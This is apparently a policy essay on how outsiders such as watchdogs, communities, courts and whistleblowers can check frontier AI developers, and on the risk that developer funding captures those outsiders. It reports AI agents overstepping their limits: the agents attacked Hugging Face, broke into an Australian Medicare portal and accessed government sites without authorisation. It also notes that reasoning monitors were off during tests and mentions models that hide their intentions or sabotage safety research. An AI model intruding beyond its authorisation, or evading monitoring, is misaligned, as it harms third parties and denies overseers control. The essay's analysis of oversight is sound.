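OpenAI anticipated the criticism in 2023, when it listed "participation washing", the use of consultation for show, among the dangers that grant applicants should address. It described its efforts as a complement to government regulation and a step towards something more ambitious. Huang and colleagues instead argue that people may accept rules they dislike if the process was fair, and that in their process every participant could make proposals and vote on equal terms.

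Both answers have some merit. OpenAI never claimed that the grants were binding, and the published data are useful to its critics. But a stepping stone should lead to a change in who decides, and after three years OpenAI still makes the final decision. Fairness among participants also can't make up for the company's freedom to ignore the result.

People's influence over a decision may depend more on their leverage than on how well they are consulted. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control of the company after "hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It is unclear from the announcement which group's view mattered, but the attorneys general could have challenged the restructuring in court, while the civic leaders could only try to persuade the company.

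Zoë Hitzig, the first author of *CoVal*, resigned from OpenAI a month after publishing it, when the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay reprinted by DT Next, she called for a board of independent experts and user representatives with binding authority over how companies use conversations for advertising. She cited German law, which gives workers up to half the seats on the supervisory boards of large companies. That law is a good precedent for partnership in Arnstein's sense, though the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who breaks ties.

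Hitzig's essay also recalls that Facebook once let users vote on its policies and then stopped. A binding vote gives users little power if the company sets a quorum they can't reach, as Facebook did. In December 2012 about 670,000 users voted, 88 per cent of them against a package of changes that included abolishing such votes. Facebook had agreed to be bound only if 30 per cent of its users, about 300 million people, took part, so it went ahead with the changes.

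Hitzig's board would have real power over the use of personal data, but no authority over whether OpenAI releases a dangerous model. It would represent the people whose data is at stake, but not the farmer who has never used a chatbot.

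## Whether civil society and affected people make decisions more checkable

A critic who checks a developer's claims does not have to represent anyone, but the critic does have to learn that there is something to check. Advocates of closer ties to communities and civil society organisations argue that outsiders would notice a good deal that official overseers miss. Written out, the argument looks like this:

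1. Outsiders notice some problems in a developer's conduct that its official overseers miss.
2. They can get evidence about that conduct, or compare it with a commitment the developer has published.
3. Someone with power over the developer has to respond to what they find.
4. So ties to these outsiders make the developer's decisions more checkable.

The premise about a response strictly concerns accountability rather than checkability. It matters here because outsiders rarely have enough evidence of their own, and they usually get the rest only when a court, legislature or regulator makes the company hand it over.

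All the premises have to hold for the same decision. If outsiders notice half of a developer's bad decisions, can document half of those, and get a response to half of the ones they document, only one bad decision in eight gets a response (0.5³ = 0.125). Recruiting more people to notice problems helps very little if nobody has to respond to what they find.

### Patrols and alarms

The theory behind the argument comes from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), in which the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz asked why the United States Congress seemed to neglect its duty to supervise government agencies. They distinguished two kinds of oversight, which they called police patrols and fire alarms. With police patrols, Congress takes the initiative and examines a sample of an agency's work for violations. With fire alarms, Congress sets up rules and procedures that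 let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about them, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress.

McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that Congress had not neglected oversight but had good reasons to prefer alarms, which rely on complaints, to patrols, in which it examines a sample of agencies' conduct itself. Much of the time on a patrol goes to conduct that nobody objects to, and problems outside the sample are missed. A complaint concerns something that at least one person cares about, and the person who complains does much of the work of finding it.

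METR's team inside Anthropic is a patrol in this sense, and a watchdog group's complaint to the attorney general is an alarm. But McCubbins and Schwartz were writing about public agencies, which have to announce new rules, invite comments and release many of their records on request. An AI developer has few such duties. Alarms also depend on someone being affected enough to complain. A risk spread thinly over the whole world, or one that has not yet harmed anyone, gives no particular person a reason to do so.

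The attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence that affected parties notice problems. According to a September update by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns over OpenAI's charitable mission, Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. METR's investigation came afterwards, so in this case an outside investigator learned where to look from an affected party's report. However, Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security staff, which most affected parties lack.

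### Comparing conduct with promises

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which lets outsiders compare a developer's conduct with its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks these frameworks, made such a comparison in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect.

The dispute was over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the safety report published with the model, said the company was treating it as "High" in cybersecurity, its first launch to be treated that way. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports the watchdog's claim that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for safeguards at that rating against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have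 them in place.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over long periods), which it believed this model lacked. But it said it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release, and that an earlier, weaker model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

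Outsiders could read the rating, the rule and OpenAI's account of its safeguards without inside help. They could not check whether the model lacked long-range autonomy, so they could show that OpenAI's conduct did not fit one reading of its promise, but not that the model was dangerous. OpenAI still responded to the accusation with a public defence, which critics could then challenge in detail.

The February complaint drew a much smaller response from the state. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No finding on the accusation has become public, and the claims in the state's November lawsuit against OpenAI rest on general law. The complaint therefore remains an allegation, which OpenAI disputes.

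The Midas Project tried again in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including one for loss of control, and had not done so. OpenAI made the promise in a newer document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to explain how the company complies with California and EU law. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian account of the same story, the framework requires OpenAI to place each new model in a risk tier from one to three for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. The Midas Project found no such tiers in the safety reports for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

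OpenAI again said it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. The Midas Project replied that this framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, a risk that OpenAI's agents had made urgent that summer.

This complaint is better than February's because anyone can check whether the three reports include the tiers. OpenAI may have assigned tiers privately, but the complaint is that it didn't publish them. If the state agreed with the Midas Project, it could seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions.

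Precise promises are the easiest to check. The Midas Project's own newsletter gives an example from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK, and a week later released one with a score of 71.9 per cent. xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. Both numbers are public, so readers can judge that excuse.

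But a precise promise can also expose a company to penalties for breaking it. Gallagher reports that Anthropic responded to SB 53 with a separate document that defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary. Not For Private Gain finds a similar gap at OpenAI. The Preparedness Framework covers models that the company uses internally, while the legally relevant document largely covers models it releases to others. OpenAI accurately describes the extra practices as going beyond what the law requires, which means the law doesn't bind the company to them. Nobody has shown that watchdogs caused companies to commit to less in their legal documents. But if broken promises bring penalties and vague ones don't, companies will write vague ones, and outsiders will have less to compare.

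### OpenAI's undertakings to the attorneys general

Not For Private Gain attempted a more systematic comparison. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in October 2025, they obtained a list of undertakings in return. Lawyers from two nonprofits, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode, went through 20 of them using public information. This is how their ratings add up:

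| Rating | Undertakings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Keeping the headquarters in California |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meeting regularly with the attorneys general |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Giving the nonprofit the staff it needs |
| Uncertain | 1 | Setting up board committees of independent directors |
| Not yet due | 2 | Publishing an annual report on the mission |

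"Presumed compliant" mostly means that nothing public suggests a breach. The frequency and content of the regular meetings, for example, are not public. This is a fair convention for lawyers, but a reader who counts 13 undertakings as kept is including eight that nobody outside OpenAI has verified.

Four of the five undertakings rated compliant can be checked from outside or on the public record, such as whether OpenAI's charter is still on its website. The rating of the fifth relied on court evidence that no campaign group could have demanded. The lawyers know that the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit has used its power to delay releases because its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that it had formally requested two delays. His testimony did not give them details of when and why the committee stepped in.

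The most important undertaking is also the hardest to check. When OpenAI's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The lawyers rated this potentially noncompliant because of the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. They cite OpenAI's disclosures that its staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI also disclosed that its monitors of the agents' reasoning did not run on those tests. This is evidence of poor decisions, but it doesn't show why the directors or staff made them, since a company that cared only about safety could also have misread the signs.

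Some of the ratings soon went out of date. The lawyers noted that OpenAI had not yet appointed the required second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site that graded the company in October, accepts that Paul Christiano's appointment on 9 September met this requirement, although nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. Critics who disliked the timing agreed that the appointment had been made, because board membership is public.

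The attorneys general could settle many of the uncertain items. The agreement entitles California's attorney general to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, and OpenAI's leaders have to meet his office regularly. He can see from the coalition's list which questions the public can't answer, which may be the list's greatest value. There is no sign yet of how much he has used it. His office opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in the same month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, but the attack alone was reason enough to investigate.

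Few people do this work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who publicly rejected OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex in February, is also one of the five lawyers who signed the September update. So public warnings about a company with billions of dollars in revenue depend to a worrying degree on a handful of specialists.

### The Australian Medicare portal

Published promises are useful only to people who have some idea of what the developer did. For months, neither the public nor the government in Australia had any idea what the developer had done.

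In June 2026 an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. Dates and day counts below use Australian time.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
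| 19 June | The agent breaks in and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in the portal | 88 |
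| 19 September | By now the prime minister's office knows | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese acknowledged that the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). The government, as the affected party, therefore did not know about the breach and could not raise an alarm for 83 days, although OpenAI knew for at least 29 of them. The government then took another 14 days to tell the public.

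Even after the notification, the Australian government depended on OpenAI for the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, first described the agents' contact with three other government sites as "entirely normal". The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that, five days after the public announcement, OpenAI apologised and said its models had accessed four government sites in ways they were not authorised to. The government's account had apparently been milder than that of the company responsible, even though the government has its own cyber agency.

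OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records, and Marles called the impact relatively minor. But the delay was unrelated to how little the agent took, so an agent that had copied something sensitive might have stayed undetected for just as long.

Once the public knew, Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents, and a minister tabled almost 100 pages in November. Anyone can now check who in Canberra knew what, and when. The papers are less informative about OpenAI because they come from the government's files. They show when the company sent its email but not why it had let an agent without normal safeguards operate on the open internet.

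### Roads in Indonesia and clinics in Uganda

Case studies like these can't show what would have happened without the outsiders. Experiments on community monitoring in other fields can, and their results are mixed.

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Government auditors normally checked about 4 per cent of such projects. Olken told a random group of villages in advance that they would certainly be audited. Separately, in some villages, he had hundreds of invitations handed out to meetings where officials accounted for the spending. People in some of these villages also received anonymous comment forms.

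To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate the materials, and surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what they had earned. Olken compared the resulting cost estimate with what officials had claimed. On average, about a quarter of the money was missing. The certainty of an audit cut missing spending by 8 percentage points. The invitations brought more people to the meetings but made little difference to the total amount missing.

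Invitations reduced theft from wages, but not from materials. Villagers who had worked on the road knew what they had earned and had a personal reason to complain. They couldn't easily tell how much gravel lay under the surface, and each would gain only a little from a slightly better road. The comment forms worked better when schools distributed them than when neighbourhood heads did, which suggests that the heads gave them mainly to friendly villagers. Audits also had limits, since project leaders who expected one gave more jobs to their relatives.

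A study from Uganda seemed to show much larger benefits from community monitoring. In *Power to the People* (2009), Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson randomly chose 25 of 50 rural clinics. Local organisations gave residents near those clinics a report card on their clinic's performance and helped residents and staff agree on a plan that residents could monitor. A year later, patients were using these clinics about 20 per cent more than the others, and deaths among children under five were 33 per cent lower.

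Those are very large effects for a few meetings, and a larger trial did not reproduce the most important one. Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson tested a similar programme at 376 Ugandan clinics (*The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability*, 2019). Treatment quality and patient satisfaction improved modestly, but the programme had no effect on child deaths or clinic use, and residents did not monitor staff more closely. Child mortality in Uganda had fallen a great deal between the two studies, so monitoring may have had less room to reduce it. The earlier study may also have overestimated the effect because it covered only 50 clinics, so the larger trial deserves more weight.

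A follow-up by Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson, *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring* (2017), is more relevant to checkability because it also tested a cheaper version that encouraged residents to take part but gave them no data on staff performance. That version improved neither care nor health.

The finding most likely to carry over to AI is that people check what they can see and what affects them personally. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can see how it treats them, much as a road worker knows his own wages. But nobody outside OpenAI can see how it isolates its test agents, just as villagers could not see that gravel was missing. The Ugandan follow-up gives a reason to doubt that consulting people without giving them evidence would help. Surveys about how a chatbot should behave are consultation of this kind, because they give respondents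 no evidence about whether the developer kept its word.

The size of the effects does not carry over to AI developers. Roads and clinics are local, and the engineers could measure missing gravel, but no instrument measures whether a developer was reckless. The disappointing results are also weak evidence about specialised watchdogs. The villagers were ordinary residents with other things to do, while the Midas Project reads safety frameworks as its job and doesn't need to persuade 40 neighbours to come to a meeting. The contrast between Olken's audits and his invitations is also easy to overstate, because the auditors' findings were to be read out at a village meeting and officials may have partly feared their neighbours.

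### Decisions with no visible victim

The evidence so far favours outside checks when harm has already happened or a developer has made a written promise. Many of the most important decisions at a frontier developer involve neither. Customers would not notice if a company trained a model in a way that taught it to hide its intentions, or let it write code for its successor with the monitors switched off. The first visible victim might appear only after a disaster, when checking is of little use.

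Harm from released products is easier to check, because the families affected know that something happened, can often read the chatbot conversations themselves, and can make the company answer in court. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports that two legal groups filed seven lawsuits in California in November 2025 on behalf of teenagers and adults they say ChatGPT harmed. In June 2026 a Canadian mother, Kristie Carrier, sued over her daughter's death, seeking damages and a court order requiring safeguards for other users (Tech Justice Law Project, *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI*, 2026). The Associated Press reports that at least eight states had sued over the chatbot's effects on users by November. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children, and the courts have not yet decided who is right.

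Campaigners have also tried going to court before a disaster happens. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX in November to stop further development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a Russian trade report. American courts usually require plaintiffs to show an injury of their own, which will be difficult when the complaint is about a risk to everyone.

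Four kinds of legal protection might close part of the gap.

#### Duties to report incidents

A law can require a developer to tell people that something went wrong. European data protection law gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the authorities after it becomes aware of a serious breach of personal data. If a similar rule had covered the Medicare portal, Australia would have heard from OpenAI by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident, because OpenAI could not report an incident it had not noticed.

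SB 53 required California's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for members of the public, as well as developers, to report critical safety incidents. But people can only report incidents they know about, and a report may go no further than the state. Inc. Russia, summarising the California complaint, writes that OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations of intrusions by its agents and that most of these incidents had not been public. Nobody outside could see the pattern across these incidents, although each victim could check its own case.

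Organisations also miss deadlines. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* cites an audit that found Services Australia, the agency at the centre of the Medicare case, had itself processed only 27 per cent of confirmed data breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025. A notification duty needs someone to enforce it, and it should require telling the people affected as well as the regulator. It should also cover harmless escapes from a test environment, since those are the only warnings outsiders would get before a disaster.

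#### Protected channels for employees

Employees can see a bad decision before it hurts anyone. While SB 53 was still a bill, Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* observed that catching a company breaking its safety policies would depend almost entirely on insiders speaking up, because legislators had just removed the independent audits.

There is decent evidence that insiders speak up. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light. Employees revealed 17 per cent of them, more than auditors (10 per cent) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7 per cent). In health care, where an employee who exposes fraud against the government can claim a share of the money recovered, employees revealed 41 per cent. The study can't count frauds that nobody discovered,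 so it doesn't show how often employees expose fraud when it occurs.

SB 53 requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous internal channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The European Commission's AI Office has also opened a confidential channel. Neither channel offers rewards like those that work in health care, and an engineer with valuable shares in the company has a lot to lose. The dismissals at OpenAI show that a dispute over what employees may tell outsiders can quickly end a career. Extending SB 53's ban on retaliation to cover reports to watchdog groups and evaluators would help employees who notice problems reach people who can publish them. This extension would also require rules on disclosing trade secrets and methods that could help an attacker.

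#### Protection for outside researchers

Researchers who test AI models without an invitation risk losing their accounts or being sued. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue or suspend good-faith researchers. Freedom to Tinker reports that speakers at a workshop that October widely agreed that outside evaluators needed more legal and technical protection. One speaker, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, pointed out that software security has established rules on whom to tell about a flaw and when, while AI researchers improvise. If a flaw also affects every company that builds on a model, it isn't clear who should be told first.

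These protections would make claims about released models much easier to check. If a developer says its model refuses to help with cyberattacks, many independent researchers could try to prove it wrong, and their results would rank near the top of the ladder of checkability because others could repeat them. The protections would not help outsiders check claims about models that only the company's staff can use.

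#### A right to a reasoned answer

Outsiders often ask good questions and get no answer. In July, Fortune (2026) asked OpenAI whether the models that attacked Hugging Face had reached the "critical" level in the company's risk policy. The founder of the Midas Project thought they plainly had. OpenAI did not answer, though a spokesperson called the attack an unprecedented incident. In September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra became the company's first model to reach that level. That does not show how OpenAI had judged the earlier models in July.

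The UK's Enterprise Act 2002 is a useful precedent. It lets government-designated consumer groups send the competition regulator a "super-complaint", and the regulator must publish a reasoned response within 90 days. If California had such a procedure and had designated the Midas Project, the state would have had to publish a reasoned response to the February complaint by May, even if only to say that it saw no case. The EU AI Act lets companies that build on a general-purpose model complain about the developer, and lets a panel of scientists alert the AI Office to dangerous models, but neither route is open to campaign groups or injured members of the public.

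A right to an answer takes up officials' time, and groups could use it to harass a company they dislike. Limiting it to designated groups reduces that danger but gives whoever draws up the list some power over the critics. A company or regulator can also answer in empty phrases. Still, a written answer gives critics a new claim to test, and a false answer could later be evidence in court.

### Which decisions gain a check

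The table applies the three premises to different kinds of decision, under the laws in force in December 2026. The last column is a judgment, not a measurement.

| Decision | Do outsiders notice? | What evidence can they get? | Who can make the developer answer? | Checking added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to publish promised safety information | Yes | The published documents | State attorney general | A lot |
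| How a released product treats its users | Yes, often after harm | Conversations and repeated tests | Courts and attorneys general | A lot, but late |
| Whether to keep promises about corporate governance | Partly | Public filings and testimony | Attorneys general | Some |
| Whether a released model has the promised safeguards | Partly | Safety reports and outside tests | State attorney general | Some |
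| How to handle an intrusion into someone else's systems | If the victim detects it or the developer reports it | The victim's own records | Courts and the victim's government | Some, but late |
| How to train a model or use it internally | Only if an employee speaks up | Almost none | Regulators, in confidence | Almost none |
| How much risk to accept in a training run | Rarely | None | Nobody in particular | None |

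Training and internal use are subject to some oversight. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public can't read them. Fortune (2026) reported that in August OpenAI asked California to add rules to the law, including monitoring while models are still in training and evaluation. Such rules would strengthen routine official oversight, but they would help outsiders only if some of the results became public or an employee could safely tell outsiders that a summary was false.

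For these hidden decisions, campaigners would probably achieve more by working to get a competent evaluator access than by trying to judge the decisions from outside. Outsiders can then check more visible facts, such as whether the evaluator got the access it asked for, what the developer removed from the report, and whether anyone acted on the findings.

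## Whether ties to outside groups open oversight to capture

Watchdogs, newsrooms and community groups that check developers need money, and most have little. Frontier developers have plenty, and they also have lawyers and attractive jobs to offer. Some critics therefore fear that ties to civil society will give developers a back door into oversight. Their argument looks like this:

1. An overseer relies on outside groups for information, staff or legitimacy.
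2. Developers can fund, recruit or intimidate those groups.
3. The overseer can't tell which groups a developer has influenced.
4. So the groups carry the developer's interests into the overseer's work.

The third premise matters most because an overseer that knows who funds a group can discount what the group says, but it never learns about a complaint the group drops for fear of losing a grant.

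The argument also assumes that money or pressure changes what groups do, but a developer might only be funding groups that already agreed with it. AI is too new a field to settle this, but researchers have studied the question in other industries.

### Corporate gifts and charities' comments

American federal agencies must publish most proposed rules, invite comments and consider those comments before finalizing the rules. A company's objection carries more weight if a charity with no obvious stake makes it too. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) examined whether companies' gifts to charities affect these comments. They matched tax records of grants by the foundations of large American companies with comments submitted to federal agencies from 2003 to 2016. The data covered 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits.

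After a company's foundation gave money to a nonprofit, the company and the nonprofit were 76 per cent more likely to comment on the same rule in that year or the next. This compares each pair's years with and without a recent gift, so a lasting shared interest, such as that of drug companies and health charities in health, does not fully explain the increase. The absolute change is small because any particular pair rarely comments on the same rule. But each company has many grantees, and for about 10 per cent of the average company's comments, a nonprofit it had recently funded also commented on the same rule.

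The wording of the comments also became more alike, by about 6 per cent of a standard deviation compared with the same pair's usual similarity. The change is small, and the statistical evidence for it is fairly weak. A separate test found that recent grantees were no closer to their donors in how negative they were about a rule, so there is no sign that they adopted the company's tone. The test was meant to rule out the possibility that grantees were using similar words to disagree.

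Regulators seemed to notice the extra support. When a recent grantee of the company had also commented, the agency's published discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comment by 16 per cent of a standard deviation. Agencies that customarily name commenters also cited the company about a third more often in these cases. These results barely changed when the researchers accounted for how much the company spent lobbying the agency.

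Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Some nonprofits may change their comments in exchange for money, or companies may fund nonprofits that already agree with them, at a time when a comment would be useful. Even in the second case, the funding can mislead a regulator, who may count five supportive charities as five independent opinions without knowing that the company funded them all.

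The statistics can't distinguish between the two explanations, but some documents support the harsher one. In 2014 the Florida branch of the NAACP, which had received money from a power company, filed comments that copied the company's lobbying material word for word. In Missouri, a coal company stopped funding another branch that had criticised coal to the federal environmental regulator. The Mobil Foundation's 1994 budget included a paragraph on "Benefits to Mobil" for most of its grants, and some of these paragraphs mentioned influence over regulation. They are rare written evidence of intent, which Carpenter and Moss require before they accept a claim of capture.

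These cases came to light through leaks, lawsuits and journalism, so the gifts involved are probably worse than average. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) estimated that only 6.3 per cent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. *Hall of Mirrors* also leaves open whether the comments changed the rules themselves, since a regulator can discuss a company's objection at length and then reject it.

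### Drug companies and patient groups

Patient groups resemble the affected parties whom an AI overseer might consult, since they speak for people with a direct stake in a regulator's decision. *Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations* (McCoy, Carniol and colleagues, 2017) examined the tax records, annual reports and websites of 104 of the largest patient groups in the United States, each with revenue of at least $7.5 million a year. At least 83 per cent took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies, and at least 39 per cent had a current or former industry executive on the board.

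Outsiders could rarely tell how much the money mattered. Only 5 per cent of the groups published exact amounts, and 52 per cent gave ranges, some as vague as "more than $1 million". Ten groups disclosed what individual donations were for, and 12 published a policy on conflicts between their mission and their donors' interests. These figures support the premise that an overseer can't tell who has influenced a group, at least where disclosure is voluntary.

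McCoy and colleagues counted ties but did not measure their effects. A group that receives 2 per cent of its income from industry may give that money little thought, and at least 20 of the 59 groups that published amounts received less than a tenth of their revenue from industry. McCoy was less cautious when he warned KFF Health News, in an interview for *Patient Advocacy Groups Rake In Donations From Pharma*, that policymakers may hear a patient's voice "speaking with a pharma accent". The Arthritis Foundation said that its corporate partners do not shape its positions, according to The Rheumatologist.

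MDedge's *Two-thirds of patient advocacy groups receive industry funding* reports on a survey from the same year, answered by 289 leaders of patient groups, mostly much smaller ones. Two thirds of the groups took industry money, but only 8 per cent of the leaders said they had felt pressure to conform to their donors' interests. This is only partly reassuring, because leaders may not want to admit to pressure, and someone who has come to see things as a donor does won't feel any.

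Together, the two studies make the premise about funding plausible for AI. Companies can fund the groups that regulators listen to, regulators often can't see the money, and groups are more active on a company's issues after the company funds them. It is still unclear how often the money changes a group's position.

### Grants from the OpenAI Foundation

The nonprofit that controls OpenAI has become one of the largest charities in the world. It owns 26 per cent of the company, a stake worth $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in 2025, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Foundation commits $250 million to help workers, economies navigate AI disruption*. In March 2026 the nonprofit pledged to give away $1 billion within a year.

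Some of the OpenAI Foundation's money goes to the kind of groups that might otherwise criticise OpenAI. The foundation's first community fund gave $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced a second round of $50 million for 163 more, an average of about $307,000 each. Recipients include legal aid offices, arts centres and local newsrooms.

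The foundation responds to worries about influence by saying that its grants are unrestricted and "product-agnostic", so grantees can use any company's AI or none. It also has a respectable reason to give, because a temporary advisory board that included the labour leader Dolores Huerta had urged OpenAI to put more money into the nonprofit and consult communities about AI's effects on them, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The foundation would also attract criticism if it gave communities nothing.

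A grantee that can choose its own software may still not feel free to criticise OpenAI. Most of the 2026 grantees were new to the fund, but any of them might hope for a second grant. Gifts without conditions can coincide with a change in what the recipient says. *Hall of Mirrors* describes an association of children's dentists that had called soft drinks a significant factor in tooth decay, but called the evidence unclear after a $1 million gift from Coca-Cola's foundation. Local newsrooms deserve particular attention because they may be the first to hear from residents near a data centre.

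Nothing in the record shows that a grantee has changed its position on OpenAI. Researchers could test for such changes, since the list of grantees is public. If the foundation shared its rankings of applicants, they could compare grantees' comments on AI bills before and after the award with those of applicants that narrowly missed out. These comments would be a useful but incomplete measure.

### Coalitions that developers help to fund

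Developers also pay for campaigns on AI policy. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, merged their rival California ballot proposals on AI and children. OpenAI promised $10 million for the campaign. The partners defended the merger as a way to protect children without confusing voters with two measures. The merger may have been good for children, but it also turned one of OpenAI's critics into its partner.

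Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and said that good policy would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. The donation could strengthen oversight and still benefit Anthropic, because a company that already has a large safety team can meet strict rules more cheaply than a rival without one. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes many state rules on AI.

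These ties are public, so a legislator who hears from Public First Action can find out about Anthropic's gift. This makes the capture argument weaker for such groups than for a charity whose funding appears only in a tax form. But people can easily mistake three groups paid by one developer for a broad movement, even when each group discloses its funding on its own website.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

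In 2025 OpenAI used subpoenas against some of its critics. Krietzberg (2025) reports in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, received two in early August, one addressed to the organisation and one to him. In Calvin's account, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #15*, a sheriff's deputy brought his to the door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI sought his private communications about SB 53, a bill Encode was supporting. He kept quiet about the subpoena until the governor had signed the bill, because he didn't want to distract from the legislation.

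OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The nonprofits called the subpoenas overly broad and a form of intimidation. OpenAI asked one of them, The Midas Project, for all its sources of funding.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied trying to intimidate anyone. In The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he says the subpoenas were part of the company's defence against Elon Musk's lawsuit. Encode had sided with Musk in that case, so OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind its critics. Kwon added that using a sheriff to serve subpoenas is standard procedure, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had only asked to harmonise it with other standards.

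Part of this defence is reasonable. Musk owns a rival AI company, and a competitor can fund a developer's critics just as the developer can fund its supporters. Encode had also filed a brief in the lawsuit. But OpenAI didn't need every private message about a state bill to investigate Musk's funding. Even OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, publicly criticised the subpoenas. The scope of the demands fits Calvin's account better than Kwon's, although lawyers often ask for more than they need, and nobody outside the company knows who decided on the wording.

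Whatever OpenAI intended, the subpoenas burdened small organisations. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that because of the dispute, insurers had refused to cover the group against claims over what it publishes. The pressure did not silence the Midas Project or Encode, which both made new accusations against OpenAI in 2026. It may have discouraged other groups from criticising OpenAI, but this would be hard to detect because a group that decides to stay quiet has no reason to announce it.

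### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

Large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practices together, and later admitted many nonprofits. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in October 2020. It said civil society's role there was shrinking, and that it had not seen the partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on some uses of facial recognition, which the partnership was never likely to support.

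The Partnership on AI could answer that more than half of its members were nonprofits and that a discussion forum can't order companies to do anything. Both points are true, but the second is close to Access Now's complaint. A company gains some legitimacy from belonging to the same forum as a human rights group, whether or not it takes the group's advice. Access Now withdrew its share of that legitimacy by leaving, but its departure also left the partnership with one less critic. Resignation therefore works best when a group can explain its reasons in public and others are ready to listen.

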